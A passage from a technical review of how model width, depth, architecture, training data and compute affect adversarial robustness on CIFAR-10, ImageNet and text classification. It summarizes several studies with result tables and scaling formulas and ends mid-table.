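Lee and Chandrakasan leave open why wide networks are more prone to this. Plausibly, a wide network fits its training images more completely, so it can lower its loss further only by increasing its margins.

They also ran the comparison in the other direction, repeatedly deleting the smallest weights of a WRN-28-10 and briefly retraining it until only 7.5% of the weights were left. Without weight decay, pruning lowered robust accuracy by less than 1 point under the corrected attack, but by more than 25 points under ordinary PGD. With weight decay, pruning raised it by less than 0.4 points under the corrected attack, but by 3.5 points under ordinary PGD. Someone using only ordinary PGD could therefore have concluded that capacity helps robustness or that it hurts, depending on whether they trained with weight decay.

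The same correction hardly changes the results for adversarially trained networks. At 4/255, a PGD-trained wide residual network of depth 28 had 65.58% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 64.82% under the corrected version. The size effects that Mądry and colleagues measured after adversarial training are therefore much less exposed to this error than their results for normal training. After normal training, the same architecture had 0.02% accuracy at 4/255 under ordinary PGD and 0% under the corrected attack. At that budget, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, normal training leaves almost no robust accuracy for size to improve.

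It's less clear that a vanishing loss explains the intermediate optimum that Kurakin and colleagues found. Two of their three attacks targeted the least likely class, for which a confident network has a very large loss, so the gradient doesn't vanish. The standard training recipe for Inception v3 also includes label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. Overfitting therefore remains a possible cause. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Lee and Chandrakasan likewise found that larger networks often did worse under attack, and correcting the attack sometimes widened the gap between sizes. On some other architectures and data sets, width made little difference with or without the correction.

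### Large pretrained vision models

These experiments used networks that are small by current standards, so they leave open whether robustness appears at a much larger scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some learned from labeled images, some from images paired with text, and others from images alone. All were tested on classifying ImageNet pictures.

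The attacks came in six categories:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the image
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, a set of corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

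Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Lower is better. They averaged it within each category and then across the six categories, and fitted one curve against the number of training images and another against the number of parameters:

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log10(images)

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log10(parameters)

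A tenfold increase in training data is associated with a fall of about 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of about 13.4 points. The improvement depends on the factor by which the size is multiplied, so each further point requires a larger increase than the last.

Larger models usually have larger training sets, and in this collection the correlation between the two was 0.59. Either curve on its own therefore takes some credit that belongs to the other factor. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

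ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log10(images) − 12.53 · log10(parameters)

Almost all the improvement is now attributed to model size. With only 36 models from many different families, this split is less certain than its decimal places imply. The size curve also fits individual models poorly. It predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of about 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters, but the actual figure was 10.3%, the lowest of any model. The DINOv2 family provides better evidence for an effect of size. Its four models range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters and were trained on the same curated set of 142 million images, and the larger ones were more robust.

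But this is a different kind of robustness from the one adversarial training aims at. Zimmerli and colleagues use black-box attacks, which make no use of a model's weights or gradients. These attacks apply transformations fixed in advance or drawn at random, and many of the changes are large and obvious to a viewer. A white-box attack such as PGD searches a tiny region around each image for the change that hurts that particular network most. A model can handle thousands of random color shifts and sketches correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to every photograph. The normally trained networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments were vulnerable in this way. Zimmerli and colleagues name the lack of gradient-based attacks as a limitation and suggest testing whether the trends hold under them.

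Their figures also have to be converted before they can be compared with robust accuracies. The ASR covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model with 80% clean accuracy and an ASR of 10% has 72% accuracy under attack. Even after conversion, the two numbers would measure accuracy against different attackers.

Training on an attack can matter more than size even for these visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with 25.6 million parameters for three more epochs with geometric patterns on half of its images. On an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy under a strong pattern it had not trained on rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. A DINOv2 model more than three times as large reached 86.5%, while a vision transformer about the size of the DINOv2 model reached only 59.5%. The ResNet50's new robustness did not carry over well to patterns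 in unfamiliar colors.

### Text classifiers

Language models offer a much wider range of sizes within one family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models, which were all trained on the same public text and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples for a classification task, such as recognizing spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. Their attacks add a short string of tokens to the text, chosen at random or by searching for tokens that make the model err. The string can contain any tokens, so no budget like 8/255 keeps the change small.

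They also counted success only on examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Without any training against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task:

- On film reviews, their main gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, the attack succeeded *more* often against a 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against one with 124 million.
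- On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no clear difference to robustness, although clean accuracy was 87.6% for the smallest Pythia model and 96.0% for the largest.

Results for the Qwen2.5 models were equally mixed, with size helping somewhat on film reviews but not on spam. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models, however, were consistently harder to manipulate into answering harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think the results differ because the chat models had already had safety training.

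They then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Adversarial training on images normally lowers clean accuracy, but the two kinds of attack are so different that this contrast may be weak evidence about capacity.

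Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because each round uses more of it in a larger model and the saving in rounds did not make up for this. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but adversarial training did not widen the gap. Large models also generalized better to a moderately different attack. When Howe and colleagues inserted the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

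Larger models also take more computation to attack, which makes "more robust" ambiguous. An attack on a larger model can take more computation and still succeed just as often. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports this for language models. Breaching larger ones took 20 times as much computation with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but the attacks succeeded about equally often at all sizes. Part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more arithmetic. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

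## Why does a wider network need stronger robust regularization?

Size alone does not protect a network against PGD, so a wide network still needs adversarial training. TRADES penalizes predictions that change under attack, and the user must choose the penalty's weight, λ. Zhang and colleagues tuned λ on small networks and used the same value, 6, for WRN-34-10, because tuning a wide network takes a lot of computation. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Boxi Wu, Jinghui Chen and colleagues tested this choice and found that the best λ grows with width.

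They noticed the problem in the training loss. Many forms of adversarial training minimize a sum of two terms:

L(x, y) + λ · max over x′ within the budget of [ L(x′, y) − L(x, y) ]

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the extra loss that an attacker can cause. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, which leaves the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES replaces the second term with its penalty for changed outputs. When Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10 with TRADES at λ = 6, the wide network had a lower clean loss but a higher penalty term.

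### Robust means correct and stable

An image counts as robust when the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. Wu and colleagues introduced perturbation stability to measure the second condition separately. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and stability gradually falls during training. They also found that this fall causes most of the late drop in robust accuracy known as robust overfitting, while clean accuracy contributes little.

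Counting the images gives an exact relation between the measures, in percentages of the test set:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy + stability − 100 + (share both wrong and unstable)

The last term is small in their TRADES experiments, about 2 points at λ = 6 for every width. Robust accuracy therefore rises when a change in training raises stability more than it lowers clean accuracy. This is why they argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy is only its result.

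### Three widths and six values of λ

Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 on CIFAR-10 at widths 1, 5 and 10 with six values of λ, three times each. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the averages in percent.

| λ | Clean, width 1 | Clean, width 5 | Clean, width 10 | Stable, width 1 | Stable, width 5 | Stable, width 10 | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 |
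|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 | 84.44 | 84.90 | 69.33 | 68.27 | 67.25 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| 9 | 73.78 | 82.77 | 84.13 | 71.92 | 70.66 | 69.08 | **48.01** | 55.34 | 55.29 |
| 12 | 72.29 | 81.59 | 83.59 | 73.33 | 72.00 | 70.18 | 47.87 | **55.61** | 55.98 |
| 15 | 70.98 | 80.69 | 82.81 | 73.79 | 72.87 | 70.87 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 |
| 18 | 70.13 | 79.97 | 82.21 | 74.63 | 73.77 | 72.04 | 47.02 | 55.43 | **56.43** |
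| 21 | 68.95 | 79.25 | 81.74 | 75.17 | 74.15 | 72.11 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 |

At every λ, wider networks had higher clean accuracy and lower stability. The λ with the highest robust accuracy rose from 9 to 12 to 18. These exact values are uncertain, because robust accuracy changes little near its peak. At width 5, for example, it stays within 0.3 points from λ = 9 to λ = 21. The direction of the trend is much clearer, as the effect of raising λ from 6 to 18 shows:

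| Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.13 | +5.30 | −0.79 |
| 5 | −4.47 | +5.50 | +0.98 |
| 10 | −2.69 | +4.79 | +2.25 |

The stronger penalty raised stability by roughly 5 points at each width, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than 6 points in the narrowest network and by less than 3 in the widest. A wide network therefore loses less clean accuracy for the same gain in stability, which accounts for most of the shift in the best λ.

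At λ = 6, stability fell by 2.08 points from width 1 to width 10, but only because the wider network had fewer images that were wrong but stable. The share of these images fell by 8.45 points, while the share that were correct and stable rose by 6.37 points. Among the images that each network classified correctly, 62.7% were stable at width 1, 64.5% at width 5 and 63.8% at width 10.

The attack may also overstate the narrow network's stability. Standard PGD raises the loss on the true label. If a network already misclassifies an image, raising that loss is unlikely to change the predicted class, so the image looks stable. The narrow network misclassified the most images, and about nine in ten of those counted as stable.

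The evidence that wider networks lose stability is more convincing for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues (λ = 1 in the general loss). Among correctly classified images, the share that were stable fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. Wu and colleagues raised λ for this method too, after clipping the penalty at zero because a failed attack can make it negative. The best λ was 1.25 at width 1, 1.75 at width 5 and 2 at width 10. Since 2 was the largest value they tried, the best λ for the widest network may be higher.

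At width 10, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. However, 2.13 points of that gain came between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2, where clean accuracy and stability barely moved. With both nearly fixed, robust accuracy could rise that much only if the share of images both wrong and unstable nearly doubled, so the 55.78% figure deserves some caution.

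### How much does width itself add?

At a shared λ, a wider network ends up at a different point on its own trade-off curve, which mixes the effect of width with the effect of the penalty. A fairer comparison picks settings with nearly equal clean accuracy:

- width 5 at λ = 12: 81.59% clean, 72.00% stable, 55.61% robust
- width 10 at λ = 21: 81.74% clean, 72.11% stable, 56.07% robust

Quadrupling the parameters added about half a point of robust accuracy. Greater width can also improve clean accuracy. At λ = 9, the networks of width 5 and width 10 had almost the same robust accuracy (55.34% and 55.29%), but the wider one's clean accuracy was 1.36 points higher.

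The step from width 1 to width 5 was much larger. Even at λ = 21, the width-5 network was 3.0 points more accurate on clean images and 7.5 points more accurate under attack than the width-1 network at λ = 6. The width-1 network does not match these results at any λ in the table.

The clean–robust gap of the network of width 10 shrank from 30.7 points at λ = 6 to 25.8 at λ = 18, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 10.4 to 13.1 points below the 95.29% that Zhang and colleagues reported for WRN-34-10 after normal training. Wu and colleagues did not train normal baselines at each width, so we can't tell from their experiment how width changes this drop in clean accuracy.

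A larger λ helps less under attacks other than PGD. In retests of individual networks at width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 added 2.06 points of robust accuracy under PGD, 1.38 under FAB, and 0.55 under an attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss. The paper also reports that width 5 slightly beats width 10 at λ = 6, but this was under PGD, and the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs. Under FAB, Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner loss, the wider network was ahead by 0.55 to 0.88 points.

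The training recipe also matters. Adversarial weight perturbation makes small worst-case changes to the weights during training, as well as to the images. When WRN-34-10 was trained this way, raising λ from 6 to 12 increased robust accuracy by only 0.33 points, from 59.01% to 59.34%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.62 points, from 84.82% to 81.20%. At λ = 18, robust accuracy was lower than at λ = 6.

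The pattern did hold on CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes. Of the three values tried, the best λ was 6 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. DenseNet, a network design in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, also needed a larger λ when it was wider, but its best value was 12 rather than 18.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six values of λ on WRN-34-10 took Wu and colleagues 192 GPU hours. To avoid this, they proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which tunes a very thin network and transfers what it learns about the balance between the two loss terms. They assume that the best *ratio* of clean loss to penalty stays about the same across widths, even though the best λ does not. The method has three steps:

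1. Find the best λ for a thin network by trial, and record the ratio ζ of its clean loss to its penalty at the end of training.
2. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
3. After each batch, update λ so that the ratio moves toward ζ:

λ ← max( λ + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / penalty), 0 )

If the penalty term is too large, the ratio of clean loss to penalty falls below ζ and λ rises. A wide network reaches a lower clean loss, so it needs a lower penalty term to keep the same ratio, and the rule raises λ to reduce it.

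The thin network had a width multiplier of 0.5. Tuning it took 18 GPU hours and gave λ = 6 and ζ = 30. The next table compares three strategies by accuracy under PGD and total computing time.

| Network | λ = 6, no further tuning | Six values tried by hand | WAR | λ reached by WAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 47.81% (30 hours) | 48.01% (72 hours) | 48.06% (30 hours) | 9.12 |
| WRN-34-5 | 54.45% (38 hours) | 55.61% (120 hours) | 55.62% (38 hours) | 14.37 |
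| WRN-34-10 | 54.18% (50 hours) | 56.43% (192 hours) | 56.46% (50 hours) | 16.43 |

For the widest network, WAR matched the manual search with about a quarter of the computation. At least part of the gain remained under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where WRN-34-10 had 54.73% robust accuracy with WAR, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Some of this gain may come from a different learning-rate schedule, which Wu and colleagues chose to limit robust overfitting. With 500,000 extra unlabeled images, WAR gave 60.02% for WRN-28-10 and 61.84% for WRN-28-20, so doubling the width still added 1.82 points.

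### Does theory predict that wider networks are less stable?

Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the drop in stability, based on the Lipschitz constant. An attack on a given image can raise the loss by at most the budget ε times the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss within the attacker's reach. A larger constant raises this limit, so an attack may increase the loss more.

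To connect this constant with width, they used the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. In this theory, training moves the weights so little from their random starting values that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Their lemma borrows its setting from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. The network is fully connected, with H layers of width m and ReLU activations. The first and last layers stay fixed, and after each step the training algorithm moves the other weights back to within R/√m of their starting values, for a constant R. If m is large enough and

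R/√m + ε ≤ c / (H⁶ (log m)³)

for some small constant c, then with high probability every image x′ within l2 distance ε of the original satisfies

length of the input gradient of the loss = O(√(mH))

The notation O(√(mH)) means "at most a constant times √(mH)". The proof takes four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the loss times a long product of the output weights, the layers' weight matrices, and matrices of zeros and ones that mark which ReLU units are active. The slope of the loss is at most a constant.
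2. At the starting weights and the original image, this product has length O(√(mH)).
3. Moving the weights and the image changes the product by at most O((R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m)).
4. The condition on R and ε makes the cube root at most of order 1/(H² log m). The change is therefore smaller than the starting value, and the bound O(√(mH)) survives.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the local Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width, which in their view explains why wider networks are more vulnerable. But the lemma only gives an upper bound. A network whose gradient has length 1 at every width satisfies it just as well as one whose gradient grows like √m. To prove that wide networks are less stable, one would need a *lower* bound that increases with width. (The law of robustness gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it decreases as parameters are added.)

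A rough calculation at the starting weights suggests that the upper bound is far from tight. In the setting of Gao and colleagues, the output weights have variance 1, so the vector of these weights has length about √m. Passing this vector back through a middle layer leaves its length roughly the same. The first layer, whose weights have variance 2/m, maps it from m units to d pixel values and multiplies its length by about √(d/m). The gradient should therefore have length about √d, whatever the width.

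The lemma's conditions are also far from practice. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the attacker's budget would have to be almost zero. The lemma covers fully connected networks and l2 perturbations, but the experiments used convolutional networks and l-infinity perturbations. The lemma also doesn't include λ, so it can't be used to determine how strong the penalty should be.

The measurements are better evidence than the lemma. During TRADES training, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest input gradient of the loss over the 10 steps of each attack, measured by the sum of its absolute values, which is the right measure for an l-infinity budget. Across widths 1, 3, 5 and 10, wider networks generally had larger gradients. An attack visits only a few points, so these numbers underestimate the true maximum. A steeper network is also not necessarily less robust, since scaling up all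 its scores makes it steeper without changing any prediction.

Gao and colleagues give a reason to prefer large networks. They proved that sufficiently wide networks reach a low robust training loss under adversarial training, and that fitting data robustly takes more capacity than fitting it normally. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A class of networks that can robustly fit any n points of dimension d needs a VC dimension of at least order n·d, while about n·log n is enough for ordinary fitting.

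### Putting the capacity in the right place

The work discussed so far scales all layers of a network together. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether capacity matters more in some layers than in others. They started from WRN-34-10, which has three groups of blocks, called stages. The last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters.

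In their first experiment, they gave each of the network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD correlated poorly with parameter count. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and about half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

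Cutting width had a similar effect. Fewer channels in the first two stages reduced robust accuracy, but fewer channels in the last stage raised it, up to a point. The preferred design keeps a width multiplier of 10 in the first two stages and uses 4 in the last, for a total of 17.05 million parameters. A network without the last stage scored 2 points lower than WRN-34-10.

Once they had fixed these proportions, more capacity helped again:

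| Scale | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Robust, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The first quadrupling of parameters added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, the next 0.9 and the last 0.4. Gains in clean accuracy also shrank, but more slowly, so the clean–robust gap grew from 29.7 to 32.8 points. Wu and colleagues likewise found little gain in robust accuracy when they increased the width from 5 to 10.

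To separate the design from the size, Huang and colleagues compared their largest network, WRN-34-R, with a standard WRN-34-12 of 66.46 million parameters. They kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy in each run:

| Training | Clean, WRN-34-12 | Clean, WRN-34-R | AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.20 | 87.85 | 49.18 | 50.03 |
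| TRADES | 84.59 | 86.02 | 51.83 | 53.46 |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 90.36 | 90.56 | 60.96 | 61.56 |

Moving capacity out of the last stage improved both measures each time, with gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points under AutoAttack. The gain under PGD was larger, at 2.26 points for standard adversarial training compared with 0.85 under AutoAttack. Robust self-training labels extra images with a trained network and uses them for adversarial training. With these extra images, WRN-34-R came close to the 61.84% that Wu and colleagues reached by raising λ on WRN-28-20, which is about twice as large.

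Huang and colleagues attribute their results to a trade-off between capacity and smoothness. They measured how far an attack can move a network's output relative to the change in the input. Shrinking the last stage lowered this ratio and increased perturbation stability. Shrinking the first or second stage reduced both clean accuracy and stability. They suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but they did not test this separately.

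Their theory is another upper bound. For a network with layer sizes h and random weights of standard deviation σ, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product over all layers of

(√h_in + √h_out) · σ

With σ fixed, wider layers increase the bound, and extra layers can increase it exponentially. But common initializations set σ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels out the width in every middle layer. Whether the bound still grows with width then depends on the scale of the output layer. As with the lemma of Wu and colleagues, the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

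Later studies also separated design from size. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared architecture components at fixed parameter budgets and derived 18 design guidelines. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposed its own residual block and scaling rule, with the stated caveat that the evidence is experimental rather than theoretical.

### Why another analysis found that width helps

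*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about width. It also defined "perturbation stability" differently, as the average change in a network's output, to a linear approximation, when a *random* perturbation within an l2 ball moves the input. A larger value therefore means a less stable network, whereas for Wu and colleagues it means a more stable one, because they count the images that stay stable.

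For very wide networks with weights that barely move, and with a standard initialization, Zhu and colleagues proved that the average change divided by ε is at most a constant times

√(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1

Here L is the depth, m the width and o the number of outputs. Because the square root grows with width while the exponential shrinks, the bound rises until m reaches L³/2, then falls toward 1. With 10 layers and 10 outputs, the bound is about 40 at a width of 16, 137 at a width of 500, and 6 at a width of 5,000.

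They tested this on fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, trained normally on MNIST. At all five depths, the measured change first rose with width and then fell. The pattern was faint in residual networks. In two-layer networks whose weights started much smaller and moved a lot during training, the change shrank steadily with width. Deeper networks were more stable than shallower ones with LeCun initialization but less stable with He initialization.

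The theorems do not contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues converted the two earlier bounds to their own measure and found that both grow like √m, where m is the network's width, while their own bound levels off. All three are upper bounds, so a quantity that stays constant as width grows can satisfy all of them. Because the bound that levels off is tighter for wide networks, the kernel theory gives no good reason to expect average stability to get worse with width.

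The results differ because the experiments used different perturbations and different networks. Random perturbations can have a small average effect even when a few directions remain dangerous, and PGD searches for those directions. In Nakkiran's linear example, random noise was harmless to a classifier that an attacker could defeat almost every time. Zhu and colleagues also trained without an attacker, so their networks had no penalty λ to adjust. Wu and colleagues measured the drop in stability in adversarially trained networks at a fixed λ, and raising λ recovers much of the lost stability.

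## How far have larger networks narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10?

The experiments on width compared a few sizes at a single depth, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied depth and width together in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained twelve wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters to WRN-46-20 with about seven times as many. They trained them once with the 50,000 standard training images and once with 500,000 extra photographs from a web collection, which an ordinary classifier had labeled.

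All twelve networks were trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, using a 10-step attack at 8/255. For each setting, the researchers trained two networks and tested the one that was more robust on held-out images. Their test combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack. On two published networks, the robust accuracies it measured were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

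### Twelve combinations of depth and width

The parameter counts below, in millions, are approximate and follow from those of Zagoruyko and Komodakis.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra photographs | Robust, extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 86.42 | 51.18 | 91.45 | 58.52 |
| WRN-40-10 | 56 | 86.27 | 51.89 | 91.47 | 59.47 |
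| WRN-46-10 | 66 | 85.98 | 52.02 | 91.71 | 59.40 |
| WRN-28-15 | 82 | 86.91 | 51.79 | 91.71 | 59.81 |
| WRN-34-15 | 104 | 86.40 | 51.12 | 91.84 | 59.61 |
| WRN-40-15 | 126 | 86.94 | 52.18 | 91.66 | 60.44 |
| WRN-46-15 | 148 | 86.73 | 52.74 | 91.78 | 60.56 |
| WRN-28-20 | 146 | 86.87 | 51.78 | 91.63 | 59.90 |
| WRN-34-20 | 186 | 87.32 | 52.91 | 92.14 | 60.90 |
| WRN-40-20 | 224 | 86.62 | 53.19 | 91.98 | 60.97 |
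| WRN-46-20 | 262 | 87.22 | 53.24 | 92.08 | 61.14 |

On the standard training set, robust accuracy rose by 2.44 points and clean accuracy by 2.37 from the smallest network to the largest, so the clean–robust gap stayed at 34 points. With the extra photographs, robust accuracy rose by 2.73 points and clean accuracy by 1.15, which narrowed the gap from 32.5 to 30.9 points. Adding the photographs raised the smallest network's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and its robust accuracy by 7.6, far more than enlarging the network did.

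Many of the differences between neighboring rows are small enough to be due to chance. When Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times on the standard images, its robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points and its clean accuracy by 1.20. Without the photographs, the clean accuracies of the eleven larger networks all lie between 85.98% and 87.32%, in no clear order.

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have nearly the same number of parameters, and both took about five hours to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without the photographs and by 0.66 with them, and their clean accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points. Gowal and colleagues concluded that deeper networks can do better at the same parameter count. The evidence that depth helps in general is thin, though. WRN-46-10, which is smaller than WRN-28-15 but deeper, was 0.23 points ahead without the photographs and 0.41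 points behind with them.

Extra width alone seems to stop helping at depth 28, where raising the width multiplier from 15 to 20 added nothing to accuracy on the standard images. At depth 46, the same increase added half a point. The sweep may also understate the benefit of width, because the wider networks were not trained with a stronger robustness penalty.

### What size contributed to the records of 2020 to 2023

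Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had helped in separate tests. They used the TRADES loss, averaged the weights over recent training steps, and replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function. Because they trained more than one size with this recipe, it is possible to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the parameters:

- Without extra photographs, the best earlier network was a WRN-34-20 with 53.74% robust accuracy. The new recipe took the same architecture to 56.86%, and WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, reached 57.20%. The recipe added 3.12 points and the larger size 0.34.
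- With extra photographs, the best earlier network was a WRN-28-10 with 59.53%. The new recipe took that architecture to 62.80%, and WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%. Here the recipe and a better selection of photographs added 3.27 points, and the larger size 3.08.

Network size grew by a factor of seven in the second case and 1.4 in the first, so the two gains alone don't show that size is worth more when data is plentiful. Later papers repeated the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 with images from generative models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling the training set. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Juntao Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the results. Two of these papers trained both sizes with the same number of images and passes: *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang and colleagues, 2022)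 and *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021).

| Extra training images | Clean, WRN-28-10 | Clean, WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-70-16 | Clean–robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2020 | 89.48 | 91.10 | 62.80 | 65.88 | 26.7 → 25.2 |
| 1 million generated, 2022 | 88.10 | 88.57 | 61.51 | 63.74 | 26.6 → 24.8 |
| 100 million generated, 2021 | 87.50 | 88.74 | 63.38 | 66.11 | 24.1 → 22.6 |

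Across the three pairs, a sevenfold increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points, which narrowed the gap between them by about 1.5 points. The sweep of twelve networks gave nearly the same gain in robust accuracy for a similar increase in size.

A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by much more than these gains. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-70-16 with a different loss, MART, and measured 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

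### How much accuracy does more compute buy?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how long researchers could keep raising robust accuracy by using more compute. They trained 320 networks over more than ten thousand GPU hours. The networks came in four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and also differed in loss, activation function, number of attack steps, training length, and whether a million generated images were added.

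They counted the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in each training run, divided the range into 19 intervals, and took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each. The best-fitting curve was

robust accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, a gain of 1.4 points for a network at 60%. Because the exponent has only one significant digit, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

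Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that more compute alone may not solve the problem. But the curve combines network size with other sources of compute and comes from runs with at most a million generated images. In these runs, the choice of loss and weight averaging explained much of the variation in robust accuracy when no generated images were used. When they were added, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

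### A formula for network size and training data

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the limit on data by training eight wide residual networks, with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They produced seven sets of images of different quality by using three generators and running some of them for fewer steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and the seven sets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. In the runs used for the formula, each network trained on almost every image only once, so a larger training set added new images rather than repeats.

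They then fitted the loss on attacked test images as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

The first term is the part of the loss that a larger network can remove, and the second is the part that more images can remove. E′ is a floor that neither can lower. (The exponent β has nothing to do with the TRADES weight, which was 5 in all these runs.) B′ and E′ depend on image quality:

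- B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)
- E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

Doubling N multiplies the first term by 2^(−0.24), or 0.847, so it removes about 15% of that term. Doubling D multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.23), or 0.853, and also removes about 15%. Which doubling helps more depends on which term is larger at the time. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives about a point more than AutoAttack:

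accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The next table applies both formulas to a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images of the best quality.

| Parameters, images | Network term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
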